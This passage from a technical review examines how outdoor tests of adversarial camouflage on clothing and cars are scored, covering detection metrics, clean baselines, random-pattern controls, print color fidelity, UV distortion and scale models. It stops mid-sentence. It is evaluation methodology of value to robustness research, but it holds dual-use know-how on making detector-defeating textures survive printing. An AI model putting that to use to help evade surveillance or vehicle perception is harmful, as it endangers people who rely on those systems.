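# Simulation-to-real gaps in outdoor tests of adversarial camouflage textures

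## What a physical camouflage test measures

Adversarial camouflage is a texture that covers much of a garment or vehicle and is computed to make an object detector fail. An object detector is a neural network that finds things such as people and cars in a picture. Surveillance systems and automated vehicles depend on these networks, so researchers test how easily a pattern can defeat them. They score most patterns in simulation first. A physical test shows whether a pattern still works after it has been printed, put on a real object and photographed. The result is nearly always a percentage, and its meaning depends on how the testers took the photographs and what they counted as a detector failure.

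### Detectors, patches and camouflage

For each picture, a detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class label such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Software then discards boxes that score below a threshold chosen by the operator. A detector can therefore fail in several ways. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped a Peugeot 307 sedan in camouflage film and photographed it outdoors. In some pictures the detectors returned no box for the car, and in others they labeled it "vase", "skateboard" or "suitcase". Often they still found the car but with lower confidence. In one example the score fell from 0.90 to 0.74, which still counts as a detection at any threshold below 0.74.

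Earlier attacks used a patch, a small print that a person holds up or wears on the chest. A patch covers one flat part of the object, and Suryanto and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, point out that it can fail when the viewing angle changes. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, call this the segment-missing problem, in which a camera at the side captures only a distorted piece of the patch. They filmed people turning in a circle and found that single patches worked when the wearer faced the camera but lost their effect as the wearer turned. Clothes covered with repeated copies of a patch did somewhat better, but fooled the detector less than half the time at almost every angle. Camouflage is meant to work from any side because every visible piece of the texture carries the effect. On a car, the texture doesn't cover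 the windows, wheels and headlights.

Vehicle camouflage was first developed in simulators. In *CAMOU*, which first appeared in 2018, Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (2019) trained a network to imitate both a simulator that applied patterns to vehicles and the detector that scored the resulting images, then searched for the pattern with the lowest detection score. For *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) filmed people walking in a printed shirt; the closest earlier work had used a patch on cardboard. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2020) sought one pattern that would work on every object of a category. In 2022, Hu and colleagues had whole T-shirts, skirts and dresses tailored from patterned cloth, and *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023)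 instead designed the patterns on rendered 3D people. Full-size cars were tested late, and as far as Di and colleagues know, theirs is the first quantitative test of full-coverage camouflage on a real vehicle.

### From texture file to score

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides a physical attack into four steps: creating the pattern digitally, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor and attacking the model. Judging a test requires a finer division, because a change at any point in the process can change the final number.

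A physical camouflage test starts with a texture file, usually a UV map, which is a flat layout that fixes which part of the image lands on which part of the 3D surface. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026), for instance, composes such maps for the T-shirt and trousers of a virtual person. Other methods produce only a square swatch. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024) compared both kinds on 1:12 model cars, which required enlarging the swatches and repeating them over the whole body. A printer then puts the texture on fabric or film, within a color gamut narrower than a screen's.

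The printed texture goes onto an object that may differ from the virtual one. Cloth folds, and the Peugeot that Di and colleagues used had a different shape from the simulated car, so they had to refit the texture panel by panel. Sun, shade and reflections alter the colors that reach the lens. The camera's distance, angle and noise also affect the image.

Many detectors take small images of a fixed size, so software shrinks each photograph first, a step that readers easily overlook. Xu and colleagues reduced their iPhone video to 416 by 416 pixels, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the same size in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*. At that size, a car that spans 300 pixels of a 1,920-pixel-wide frame shrinks to 65 pixels and loses much of the fine detail in its pattern. Hu and colleagues halved their images for YOLOv3 but not for the other three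 detectors they tested. Repeating such a test with the same shirt but a different image size may give a different result.

The choice of detector matters at least as much. Surveys use "white-box" and "black-box" to describe what an attacker knows. According to Wei and colleagues, a white-box attacker has the network's structure and parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Camouflage papers use the terms more narrowly. A white-box score comes from the detector the designers optimized the pattern against, and a black-box score comes from any other detector. For example, *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) treats YOLOv3 as white-box and all its other detectors as black-box. In *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, Yan and Yin (2025) call an attack on a different detector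 a black-box transfer attack, but Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) classify it as "grey-box" in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*. It is therefore safer to check which detector the designers used than to rely on the label.

A pattern can be much less effective against a detector other than the one used to design it. In digital tests by Xu and colleagues, the shirt pattern succeeded in 74 percent of frames when YOLOv2 was used for both design and scoring, but in 10 to 13 percent when the two detectors differed. Zhang and colleagues tested real clothes optimized on an ordinary detector. The clothes defeated that detector in 96.09 percent of frames and a version trained to resist attacks in 5.47 percent. All the results for the Peugeot are black-box in this sense, because its texture was optimized against YOLOv3, which was not among the six detectors tested.

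The last part of the test is the scoring rule, which determines whether the detector's boxes match the true box around the target. Someone draws the true box in every photograph, often by hand.

Papers report scores in three settings:

- **Simulation.** Software renders a textured 3D object, or pastes the pattern into existing photographs. The 2025 vehicle study above rendered its car in the driving simulator CARLA from eight elevations and at every two degrees around the car, which makes 1,440 viewpoints.
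- **Scale model.** The testers cover a model car, typically at 1:12 or 1:24, and photograph it.
- **Full-size object or person.** A real car carries the film, or a person wears the clothes.

"Physical" in an abstract can mean either of the last two.

### Miss rate, precision, AP@0.5 and attack success rate

All the usual scores start from the overlap between the detector's box and the true box. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not touch. By the common convention a box is correct if it has the right label and an IoU of at least 0.5. A correct box is a true positive (TP), a box that matches no real target is a false positive (FP), and a real target without a correct box is a false negative (FN). Then:

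Precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Miss rate = FN / (TP + FN)

Recall = 1 − miss rate

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right. Miss rate is the share of real targets that it failed to find.

Average precision (AP) removes the dependence on a single confidence threshold. The scorer ranks all boxes of one class from most to least confident and goes down the list, recording precision and recall after each box. Recall can only rise along the way, while precision goes up and down. AP@0.5 is the area under the resulting curve, with 0.5 as the IoU requirement:

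AP = sum over k of (R_k − R_(k−1)) × P_k

Here R_k is the recall at step k, and P_k is the precision at that step or, in a common variant, the highest precision at any recall of at least R_k. A low AP means the detector performs poorly, so the camouflage is effective.

Attack success rate (ASR) has no fixed definition. The plainest version is:

ASR = photographs without a correct box / all photographs

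Zhang and colleagues apply this rule with an IoU of 0.5 and a confidence threshold of 0.5. Hu and colleagues use the same rule but average the result over nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9. In their digital test, Xu and colleagues counted a frame as a success only if the detector missed the person in the adversarial shirt and found a plainly dressed person. The survey by Wei and colleagues defines attack success rate (ASR) over only the objects that the detector finds without an attack.

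Suppose a tester takes 100 photographs of one camouflaged car, with nothing else in view, and sets the confidence threshold at 0.5.

| What the detector returns | Photographs | For miss rate and plain ASR | For precision of the class "car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Car" box in the right place | 60 | found | true positive |
| Box in the right place, label "suitcase" | 12 | missed | not counted |
| "Car" box in the wrong place (IoU 0.3) | 8 | missed | false positive |
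| No box | 20 | missed | not counted |

The miss rate is 40 / 100, or 40 percent. Because each photograph contains one car, the plain ASR is also 40 percent. Precision is 60 / 68, or about 88 percent, because only the misplaced boxes count as false positives. If the tester pools all classes, the "suitcase" boxes also count as false positives, and precision falls to 60 / 80, or 75 percent. The ASR also depends on what the tester counts. It is 28 percent if any well-placed box counts as a detection, whatever its label, and 20 percent if only photographs with no box at all count as successful attacks.

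AP also depends on how the boxes are ordered by confidence. Suppose the 40 most confident "car" boxes are correct, the 8 misplaced ones come next, and the other 20 correct ones come last. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.40, then dips and rises to 0.882 at a recall of 0.60, where the list ends. With the highest-precision variant, AP@0.5 is 0.40 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.882, or about 57.6 percent. It would be 52.9 percent if the misplaced boxes were the most confident and 60 percent if they were the least confident. The miss rate is the same in all three cases.

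AP usually includes boxes below the operating threshold. Suppose the detector did draw a correct "car" box in 15 of the 20 photographs counted as having no box, but with a confidence of only 0.3. The miss rate stays at 40 percent because the software discarded those boxes, but AP@0.5 rises to 71.6 percent. For the uncamouflaged Peugeot, the detector SSD had a miss rate of 14.10 percent and an AP@0.5 of 99.50 percent. AP cannot be appreciably higher than the greatest recall on the curve, so this AP must include boxes that the miss rate left out. A camouflage that only pushes confidence below the threshold will look strong by miss rate or ASR but weak by AP.

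Precision and miss rate can support opposite conclusions about whether a camouflage works, so reading only one can mislead. When Di and colleagues tested the detector YOLOv5 on their scale model, its precision was 97.40 percent without camouflage and 45.13 percent with it, which means more than half of its boxes were wrong in the camouflaged case. But the miss rate also fell, from 31.56 to 19.84 percent, so the detector found the camouflaged model more often than the plain one.

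### The clean baseline

Detectors also miss some uncamouflaged objects, so a test compares the camouflaged score with a clean baseline, which is the detector's score on the same object without camouflage under the same conditions. The effect of the camouflage is the camouflaged score minus the clean score. The camouflage worked if this difference is positive for miss rate or ASR, or negative for precision or AP.

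If the tester repeats each of the 100 invented photographs with the plain car and the detector misses it in 25, the raw ASR is still 40 percent, but the camouflage's effect is 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points. The detector's normal failure rate accounts for more than half of the "successes". Wei and colleagues' definition instead excludes the photographs in which the detector missed the plain car. If the detector misses the camouflaged car in 20 of those 25 photographs and 20 of the other 75, their ASR is 20 / 75, or about 27 percent. The same photographs can therefore correctly yield 40 percent, about 27 percent or 15 percentage points, depending on the measure used.

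That definition needs matched pairs of images, which are easy to produce in a simulator but hard to get outdoors. About a week passed between the clean and the camouflaged photographs of the Peugeot while a workshop printed and applied the film, so Di and colleagues compare totals for the two sets rather than individual pictures.

Subtracting the miss rate for plain cars makes a large difference in real data. In simulation, YOLOv5 missed 28.78 percent of the plain cars and 59.50 percent of the camouflaged ones, so the effect of the camouflage is 30.72 points, about half the raw figure. On the real car, SSD missed 14.10 percent of the plain views and 12.70 percent of the camouflaged ones. The effect is −1.40 points, although the 12.70 percent alone might look like a modest success. The authors attribute the negative result partly to the week between the two sessions.

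Baselines measured by AP are often well below 1 too. *CNCA* (2024), another vehicle study, reports an AP@0.5 of 0.712 for the normal car texture. A perfect baseline may result from how the test was set up. In the digital test by Hu and colleagues, the clean AP is 1.000 because they used the detector's own boxes on the unaltered photographs as the ground truth. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of a pattern, but it doesn't measure how many people the detector misses without one.

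### The random-pattern control

A car in a loud multicolored wrap might be harder to detect even if the pattern wasn't optimized, because it looks unlike most cars in the detector's training data. Comparison with a clean baseline can't rule this out, so the test also needs to score the same object covered in an unoptimized pattern.

Tests of adversarial clothing now normally include a control pattern that has not been optimized. Hu and colleagues made clothes with repeated random colors, which had a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 0.087 on YOLOv2, compared with 0.743 for the optimized texture. The optimization therefore accounts for about 66 of the 74 percentage points, and the unusual clothes or ordinary misses account for about 9. On Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, the random clothes had an ASR of 0.000. The 2023 clothing study used two controls, a lattice of random colors and a random camouflage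 pattern. Wang and colleagues also include a random camouflage pattern, which is a stricter control than colored squares because it looks much more like the optimized texture.

The random texture used as a control can also lower detection scores. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues measured an AP of 88.52 percent for Faster R-CNN on people in a random texture and 0.03 percent on people in the adversarial one, so the adversarial pattern almost certainly caused the drop. But when they added a defense that locates suspected patches and removes them from the image, AP on the random texture fell to 48.46 percent. The defense most likely flagged harmless clothing as a patch and removed part of the person. Without the control, all of that loss would have been attributed to the camouflage. With another detector, FCOS, AP on the random texture was only 63.67 percent even without any defense. Their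 table has no score for plain clothes, so it is impossible to tell whether the random texture or the rendered figure was responsible. The four sets of clothes they had made for physical tests all used optimized textures, so the control exists only in simulation.

Vehicle tests tend to have the opposite gap, with a clean baseline but no random wrap. The 2024 comparison on 1:12 models used six cars with adversarial textures and one unpainted car, and Di and colleagues photographed their Peugeot plain and camouflaged. Neither test included a car with a random wrap, so their data cannot separate the effect of the optimized pattern from the effect of covering a car in any unusual pattern.

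## Printing the texture on fabric and vehicle film

A texture file stores each pixel as amounts of red, green and blue (RGB) light. A printed surface can only reflect part of the light that falls on it, so its colors depend on the ink, the material and the lighting. The flat pattern also has to bend around a body or a car door and line up at the seams. A tester can measure most of these changes before taking any photographs outdoors.

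### From screen colors to ink and dye

A screen makes colors by adding light, while a printer uses cyan, magenta, yellow and black (CMYK) inks to absorb some of the light that a white material would reflect. The color gamut is the range of colors that a particular combination of printer, ink and material can produce. Di and colleagues point out that consumer printers can't reproduce every color that RGB values can describe, so a texture optimized only on a computer may change color when printed.

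Printing software replaces each color outside the gamut with one inside it, usually a duller one. This can also remove contrast. If the software maps two saturated greens in a texture to the same printable green, the border between them disappears.

The gamut also depends on the material. Polyester is usually printed by dye sublimation. A heated press turns dye on transfer paper into gas, which enters the fibers. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a shirt and trousers sewn from cloth printed this way, and a hat made by pressing the texture onto a blank white one. Hu and colleagues also printed on polyester. Sublimation dye holds poorly on cotton, so printers use other dyes or pigment inks. On vehicle film, the ink stays on the surface, often under a clear protective layer. Cloth also has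 small shadows between its threads, which smooth film lacks. Color measurements from film therefore don't apply to cloth, even when both are printed from the same file.

Two prints can match indoors and differ in sunlight, an effect that color scientists call metamerism. It arises because a camera adds up light over many wavelengths. For one color channel:

response = sum over wavelengths of (light power × surface reflectance × sensor sensitivity)

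Cloth and film prints that match under an indoor lamp can differ in sunlight. For example, if a camera's red channel responds equally to two narrow bands of wavelengths, and the lamp has a power of 1.5 in the first band and 0.5 in the second, a cloth print that reflects half the light in both bands gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.0. A film print that reflects 60 percent of the first band and 20 percent of the second also gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. Under sunlight with a power of 1 in each band, the cloth still gives 1.0 but the film gives 0.8. White fabric can also look bluer outdoors than under a lamp that emits little ultraviolet, because many fabrics contain brighteners that turn ultraviolet light into visible blue.

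### Color difference in CIELAB

Equal steps in RGB values don't look equally large to people, so print shops usually measure color errors in CIELAB. This system describes a color by three coordinates. L\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. a\* runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b\* from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The simplest measure of color difference is the straight-line distance between two colors:

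ΔE = √((ΔL\*)² + (Δa\*)² + (Δb\*)²)

Suppose the file asks for a strong red at (50, 70, 50) and the print measures (48, 52, 38). Then:

ΔE = √(2² + 18² + 12²) = √472 ≈ 21.7

People can just about notice a difference of 2 between two samples side by side, so this error is obvious. Lightness hardly changed, and neither did hue, which depends on the ratio of b\* to a\*. But the distance from neutral gray, √(a\*² + b\*²), fell from 86.0 to 64.4, so the print lost a quarter of its colorfulness. This often happens when the target color lies outside the gamut.

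A reported color difference should include the name of the formula, because formulas give different values. CIEDE2000, a later formula that gives less weight to errors in saturated colors, puts the same two reds only about 5 apart. The tester also has to know which RGB standard the file uses, because the same RGB values represent different colors in different standards.

The right instrument is a spectrophotometer, which lights a small area of the print and records how much light the area reflects at each wavelength. Software can then calculate the CIELAB values under daylight and indoor lamps, revealing any metamerism before the print leaves the workshop.

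CIELAB models human vision, but a detector works from the camera's RGB values. A ΔE of 5 in one color may affect the detector's output much more than a ΔE of 20 in another. ΔE therefore measures how faithful the print is, but it can't be used to predict how many detections the error will change.

### The non-printability score

The non-printability score (NPS) estimates how much of a texture lies outside the gamut. For every pixel, it takes the distance to the nearest printable color, and then it adds up the distances:

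NPS = sum over pixels p in T of ( min over c in C of ‖p − c‖ )

T is the texture and C is the set of colors the printer can produce. Di and colleagues say the distance between colors is typically measured in CIELAB. If (48, 52, 38) is the closest printable color to the red in the example, each pixel of that red adds 21.7 to the score.

Because the score is a sum over pixels, it grows with the number of pixels. A texture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with a tenth of its area in that red, and everything else printable, scores about 2.17 million. The same design at twice the resolution scores four times as much, although the print looks the same. Dividing by the number of pixels gives 2.17 in both cases, but a barely visible error of 2.17 in every pixel would give the same average. The average is more informative when reported with the largest distance and the share of pixels that are far from any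 printable color.

Di and colleagues calculated the score before printing the film for their Peugeot but didn't publish it. They also didn't report measured colors for the finished film, so readers can't tell how much of the weak outdoor effect came from color.

Earlier work included the score in the quantity that the optimization minimizes. Xu and colleagues object that it is hard to decide how much weight to give the score, and that its lack of smoothness makes the optimization difficult. Neither problem affects a tester who only wants to check a finished file.

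For a tester, the score's main weakness is that it is calculated without measuring the print, so a blocked nozzle or an overheated press leaves it unchanged. The set C is valid for only one material, so a score calculated for paper doesn't apply to polyester. The formula leaves out gloss, outdoor light and the camera. It also treats each pixel separately, so it ignores ink that spreads into neighboring areas.

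Zhou and colleagues keep unprintable colors out of the texture from the start. They reduce it to six colors and convert each from RGB to CMYK and back with an ICC profile, a file that describes how a particular device reproduces color. The printer should be able to make the resulting colors, and the texture uses only these and mixtures of them. The method depends on an accurate profile. If the fabric or the press temperature changes, the profile no longer matches the printed colors, so the finished cloth still needs measuring.

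### Photographing a printed color chart

Two clothing studies measured the color change directly. They printed a chart of known colors on cloth, photographed it and fitted a formula that predicts the photographed color from the color in the file. Xu and colleagues printed their chart on a T-shirt, photographed it with an iPhone X and obtained 960 pairs of colors. They fitted a quadratic polynomial, which has 10 coefficients for each of the three color channels.

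*Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* used 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 colors and a polynomial of degree six, with 84 coefficients per channel. The degree was chosen by fitting the formula to a random half of the pairs and testing it on the other half. Over 20 such splits, the average error was lowest at about degree six. A quadratic formula was therefore too simple for that cloth and camera. This doesn't show that the earlier T-shirt needed a more complex formula, because the printing and photography were different.

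A formula with 84 coefficients can closely fit half of the 729 pairs (about 364) and still predict other colors badly, so testing on held-out colors is essential. Both studies fitted the formula by squared error, which gives no ΔE. A tester can add a more readable check by printing a few extra patches and reporting the ΔE between the predicted and photographed colors.

A photographed chart captures the combined effect of ink, fabric, lamp and camera, which the non-printability score can't do, but it doesn't separate them. If the photograph is too yellow, the cause may be the dye, the lamp or the phone's automatic color correction, and the formula's predictions will include all of these effects. A formula fitted indoors may therefore be wrong outdoors. The chart is also flat, so it has no folds and shows any shine from only one direction.

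Both studies applied the correction to the simulated texture, so the detector in the simulation received colors closer to the printed ones. This makes the simulated score a better predictor of the physical score, but it does not improve the print, and colors outside the gamut remain unprintable.

### Gloss and fine detail

A matte surface scatters light in all directions, so its color looks similar from every side. A shiny surface also reflects some light like a mirror. On printed film, this reflection has the color of the sun or sky and hides the pattern beneath it. The reflection moves with the camera, so no single correction to the texture can remove it.

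Di and colleagues chose a matte PVC film for this reason. They argue that highlights would add fine false detail to the image and dilute the pattern. They didn't test a glossy film, so their results don't show how much the choice helped. But matte film scatters some white light toward the camera at every viewing angle, which makes dark colors lighter and saturated colors paler. The color patches should therefore be on the final film, with any protective layer already in place.

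Simulators differ in how they treat shine. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual car with two shades of gray, one for the area that would carry the texture and one for the rest. Under strong light, reflections changed the shades so much that parts of the body came out nearly the same gray as the doors. The renderer that Wang and colleagues used for clothing gives each point a color that doesn't depend on the viewing direction. It can make a whole figure brighter or darker, but it can't show a sheen that appears only from one side. This probably matters little for plain cotton, but smooth polyester can be noticeably shiny in the sun.

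A gloss meter measures a print's shine directly. Without one, a tester can photograph a black patch of the print from several angles under a fixed lamp. Black ink scatters little light, so if the patch looks brighter from some angles, most of the difference comes from shine.

Fine detail can also disappear between the file and the photograph. Xu and colleagues compared two versions of their shirt pattern. The sharper one succeeded in 82 percent of frames in simulation but only 51 percent with the real shirt, while the smoother one dropped less, from 74 to 57 percent. They suggest that the camera captured the sharp pattern poorly. Ink spreading in the fabric could have the same effect, and their test can't distinguish the two. Printing progressively thinner lines beside the texture would show how much detail the fabric itself can hold.

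### Seams, cut pieces and wrinkles

A tailor makes a T-shirt from separate flat pieces, so the UV map for a garment has to match the sewing pattern. The map in the 2023 clothing study consists of the flattened pieces of cloth from which the virtual shirt is made, with distances on the map matching those on the shirt, so the pieces could be printed, cut out and sewn together. Points that touch on the finished shirt may lie far apart on such a map, for instance where a bottom corner of the front joins a corner of the back. If the cutter is a centimeter off, the pattern breaks at the seam, although it is continuous in the file and on the simulated shirt.

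Hu and colleagues designed a repeating texture to work wherever it is cut, which avoids the need for exact placement. In a digital test, they pasted pieces of several patterns onto photographs of people. A complete adversarial patch lowered the AP of YOLOv2 to 0.352. Pieces taken at random from a tiling of that patch gave an AP of 0.827, so most of the effect was lost. Random pieces of the repeating texture gave 0.362.

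The attack's success still depended on the garment. With this texture on real clothes, the mean attack success rate was 0.893 for a dress, 0.771 for a T-shirt and 0.287 for a skirt, compared with 0.092 for random colors. Hu and colleagues explain that the camera captures more of the texture on larger clothes. A success rate measured on one garment therefore can't be applied to another made from the same cloth.

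Wrinkles hide some parts of a pattern and compress others. Xu and colleagues measured this by printing a checkerboard on a shirt and tracking up to 8 × 16 of its corners from one video frame to the next. A tester can use the same method to check whether the cloth moves more in a physical test than it did in the simulation.

Two comparisons suggest that cloth movement matters a great deal. In the 2023 study, clothes with a texture designed on moving, warping cloth defeated Faster R-CNN in 85.94 percent of frames. Clothes with a texture designed on a fixed 3D shape did so in 19.27 percent, and clothes with a random camouflage pattern never did. For Xu and colleagues' shirt, leaving cloth deformation out of the design lowered the physical success rate on YOLOv2 from 57 to 37 percent. In both studies the two designs are different patterns, so the results show the effect of ignoring wrinkles during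 design but not how much wrinkles weaken any one pattern.

Vehicle film doesn't wrinkle if the fitter applies it well, but it has to stretch over curved panels. Stretching enlarges the pattern and thins the ink, which makes the color paler. The fitter also trims the film at door gaps and handles. Di and colleagues list four likely reasons, among others, for the weak result on their car: stretching, cropping, joining panels, and blur from enlarging a texture made for a 1:24 model. They didn't measure these effects separately.

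Di and colleagues also observed that the uncovered windows, wheels and headlights sometimes led a detector to label the car as another kind of vehicle, such as a truck or bus, instead of missing it. The simulated car needs the same parts uncovered as the real one, or the simulation will overstate how well the camouflage works.

### UV distortion

Some distortion comes from the UV map itself. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a hemisphere whose UV map is the view from directly above. At the top, a centimeter of texture covers about a centimeter of surface. At 60 degrees from the top, where the surface is steeper, it covers two, because the stretch is 1 / cos 60° = 2. The simulator stretches the texture to fit, and the optimization adapts the pattern to that stretching. A flat print doesn't stretch the same way when applied, so the real object carries a different pattern from the one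 that worked in simulation.

Liu and colleagues corrected the flat map of a car's surface in Maya, a 3D modeling program that colors stretched areas purple, compressed areas red and undistorted areas gray. Starting from the middle of each surface, they moved the map's points until the surface was nearly all gray. A small distortion remains because a curved surface can't be flattened exactly.

They then printed the textures, stuck them on a 1:20 model car and filmed it on a turntable. Unlike the vehicle tests in the previous section, this test included a random pattern. The table gives the percentage of video frames in which each detector found the car, so a lower percentage means more effective camouflage.

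| Detector | Plain car | Random pattern | Camouflage, corrected map | Camouflage, uncorrected map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 81.8 | 81.8 | 9.1 | 45.5 |
| YOLOv3 | 62.5 | 44.3 | 1.1 | 79.5 |
| SSD | 84.1 | 95.5 | 70.5 | 81.8 |
| DETR | 80.7 | 69.3 | 20.5 | 47.7 |
| DINO | 58.0 | 45.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| DDQ | 78.4 | 70.5 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

Without the correction, all six detectors found the car more often. The increase ranged from about 9 percentage points for DDQ to 78 for YOLOv3. According to Liu and colleagues, the distortions on the printed texture were hard to see, so looking at the finished car is not enough to rule them out.

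The YOLOv3 result needs another explanation besides distortion. With the uncorrected map, YOLOv3 found the car in 79.5 percent of frames, more often than the plain car (62.5 percent) or the car with the random pattern (44.3 percent). Distortion can make camouflage ineffective, but it's hard to see why that alone would make the car easier to find than a plain one. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues optimized a new texture for the uncorrected map, so the two camouflaged cars carried different patterns. The new pattern may happen to have features that lead YOLOv3 to detect a car. Differences between the recordings may also have contributed. The table supports the conclusion that an uncorrected map can ruin a result, but the 78-point increase doesn't measure distortion alone.

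The way a texture is printed can also bias a comparison between methods. Some of the earlier methods that Liu and colleagues tested paint the faces of a 3D model directly and have no usable flat map to print. For these methods, the team printed rendered pictures of the car and cut out the textured parts. Faster R-CNN detected the car in 68.2 percent of frames with one such method, FCA, and in 9.1 percent with the team's own method. Part of that difference may come from the improvised prints.

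### Checks before going outdoors

A strip of color patches at the edge of each printed sheet or roll makes later measurement easy. It should contain every main color of the texture, plus white, black and a middle gray. The tester measures the strip after all heating, coating and washing, and reports each color separately because an average can hide a serious error. For example, if four colors in a six-color texture have a ΔE of 3, one has 5 and one has 22, the average is only 6.5.

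Marks printed a known distance apart reveal stretching. If two marks printed 10 centimeters apart are 11 centimeters apart on the car door, the film has stretched by 10 percent in that direction. Marks on both sides of a seam show whether the pieces line up.

The tester next photographs the print flat, straight on and in even light, using the same camera as in the outdoor test. The tester then puts the photographed texture on the simulated object in place of the original file and scores it again. This is more useful than running the detector on the photograph alone, since a flat piece of cloth isn't a person and the detector should find nothing. Suppose the attack success rate is 80 percent with the file, 65 percent with the photographed print and 45 percent outdoors. Then 15 of the 35 percentage points were lost in printing and photographing the texture, and the other 20 were lost later,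 from causes such as fit, distance and weather. The random-pattern control should go through the same steps.

Finally, the tester prints the file a second time, preferably on another day and from another roll. For a car, one extra panel is enough. If the red patch measures (48, 52, 38) on the first print and (47, 50, 36) on the second, the prints differ by √(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3. This is much smaller than the error of 21.7 from the target, so reprinting with the same equipment won't correct the color. The tester should also run the second print through the simulation. If two prints of one texture score 10 points apart there, a 5-point difference between two textures outdoors may be due to print variation alone.

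## Testing on scale-model cars

Di and colleagues note that most physical tests of vehicle camouflage have used model cars. The usual scales run from 1:10 to 1:24, so a model of a 4.8-meter car is between 20 and 48 centimeters long.

They give three reasons for avoiding real cars. A full wrap is so expensive that an ordinary research budget covers only a few attempts, although they don't give a price. Preparing the car, applying the film and photographing it outdoors take a long time. Light, weather and background also keep changing, which makes a result hard to repeat. In *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2024) also cite limited budget and time. They printed their patterns on an HP color printer, cut out the pieces and stuck them to a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5.

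Suryanto and colleagues followed an earlier study in 3D-printing two 1:10 Tesla Model 3s, one to leave plain and one to camouflage. *CNCA* did the same with two 1:12 Audi E-Trons. The Audi is convenient because the simulator CARLA includes it and official 1:12 models exist, so the physical car can have the same shape as the virtual one.

Researchers were still using scale models in 2026. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) used a 1:18 factory model covered in matte film, and *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected patterns onto 3D-printed cars 18 centimeters long. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) instead tested a printed camouflage on a full-size Audi.

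### Equivalent distance and width in pixels

An object of width W that faces the camera at distance d fills this angle:

angle = 2 × arctan(W / 2d)

The angle a car spans in the camera's view depends only on the ratio of its visible width to its distance. A car 4.8 meters long, seen side-on from 24 meters, spans 2 × arctan(0.1), or 11.4 degrees. Its 1:12 model is 40 centimeters long and spans the same angle from 2 meters. The equivalent full-size distance is the measured distance multiplied by the scale factor, here 2 × 12 = 24 meters.

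The width in the photograph also depends on the lens:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × W / d

The focal length in pixels is the focal length in millimeters divided by the sensor width in millimeters, times the image width in pixels. A camera with a 24-millimeter lens, a 36-millimeter-wide sensor and images 6,000 pixels wide has a focal length of 4,000 pixels. The real car at 24 meters and the model at 2 meters both appear 4,000 × 0.2 = 800 pixels wide in its images. If software shrinks the image to 640 pixels wide for the detector, both cars shrink to about 85 pixels.

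The perspective also matches that of a full-size car, because every part of the model is a twelfth of the size and a twelfth of the distance away. This holds only if the tester scales the camera's position in all three dimensions.

Small errors in position become large ones at full size. Li and colleagues simulated distances from 5 to 50 meters. To cover the same range with a 1:24 model, the camera must be between 21 centimeters and 2.1 meters away. At that scale, an error of 5 centimeters corresponds to 1.2 meters. The point on the car from which the tester measures the distance also matters. When a 20-centimeter model is seen from the front, its bumper is 10 centimeters closer to the camera than its center, which corresponds to 2.4 meters on a real car.

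Converting distances to full size helps catch mistakes. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* gives the camera distances for its 1:12 models as 5 and 10 centimeters, equivalent to 60 centimeters and 1.2 meters at full size. At 5 centimeters, the lens in the example above would take in a strip 7.5 centimeters wide, less than a fifth of the model car's length. The figures are probably a misprint. Distances of 50 centimeters and 1 meter would correspond to 6 and 12 meters, within the range that the study simulated.

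### What does not scale

Camera height is easy to get wrong. A person who stands 2 meters from a 1:12 model on the ground and holds a phone at 1.5 meters photographs it at a downward angle of about 37 degrees, which is equivalent to photographing a real car from a height of 18 meters. To match a real camera height of 1.5 meters, the lens has to be 12.5 centimeters above the ground.

A camera that is too high probably makes the camouflage look stronger. In simulations for *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, the AP@0.5 of YOLOv3 on a car with the pattern by Suryanto and colleagues was 65.19 percent at a camera elevation of 0 degrees, 19.34 percent at 30 degrees and zero at 45 degrees. The study attributes the higher score at low elevation to the tires, which are visible from there, carry no camouflage and are a strong cue for the detector. The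 plain car also became harder to detect, but only at steeper angles, with an AP of 96.24 percent at 30 degrees, 85.42 at 45 and 45.30 at 60.

Missing detail in the wheels and windows most likely has the same effect. A model may have smooth tires, solid plastic windows and no interior. Since detectors rely on these parts, a crude model is harder to detect with or without camouflage, which raises the raw attack success rate. Subtracting the clean baseline may not remove the whole error, because the detector probably relies on the wheels most when a pattern has already disrupted the rest of the car.

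Depth of field is the range of distances that appears sharp. When a lens focuses at distance d, a point at distance z spreads into a disk:

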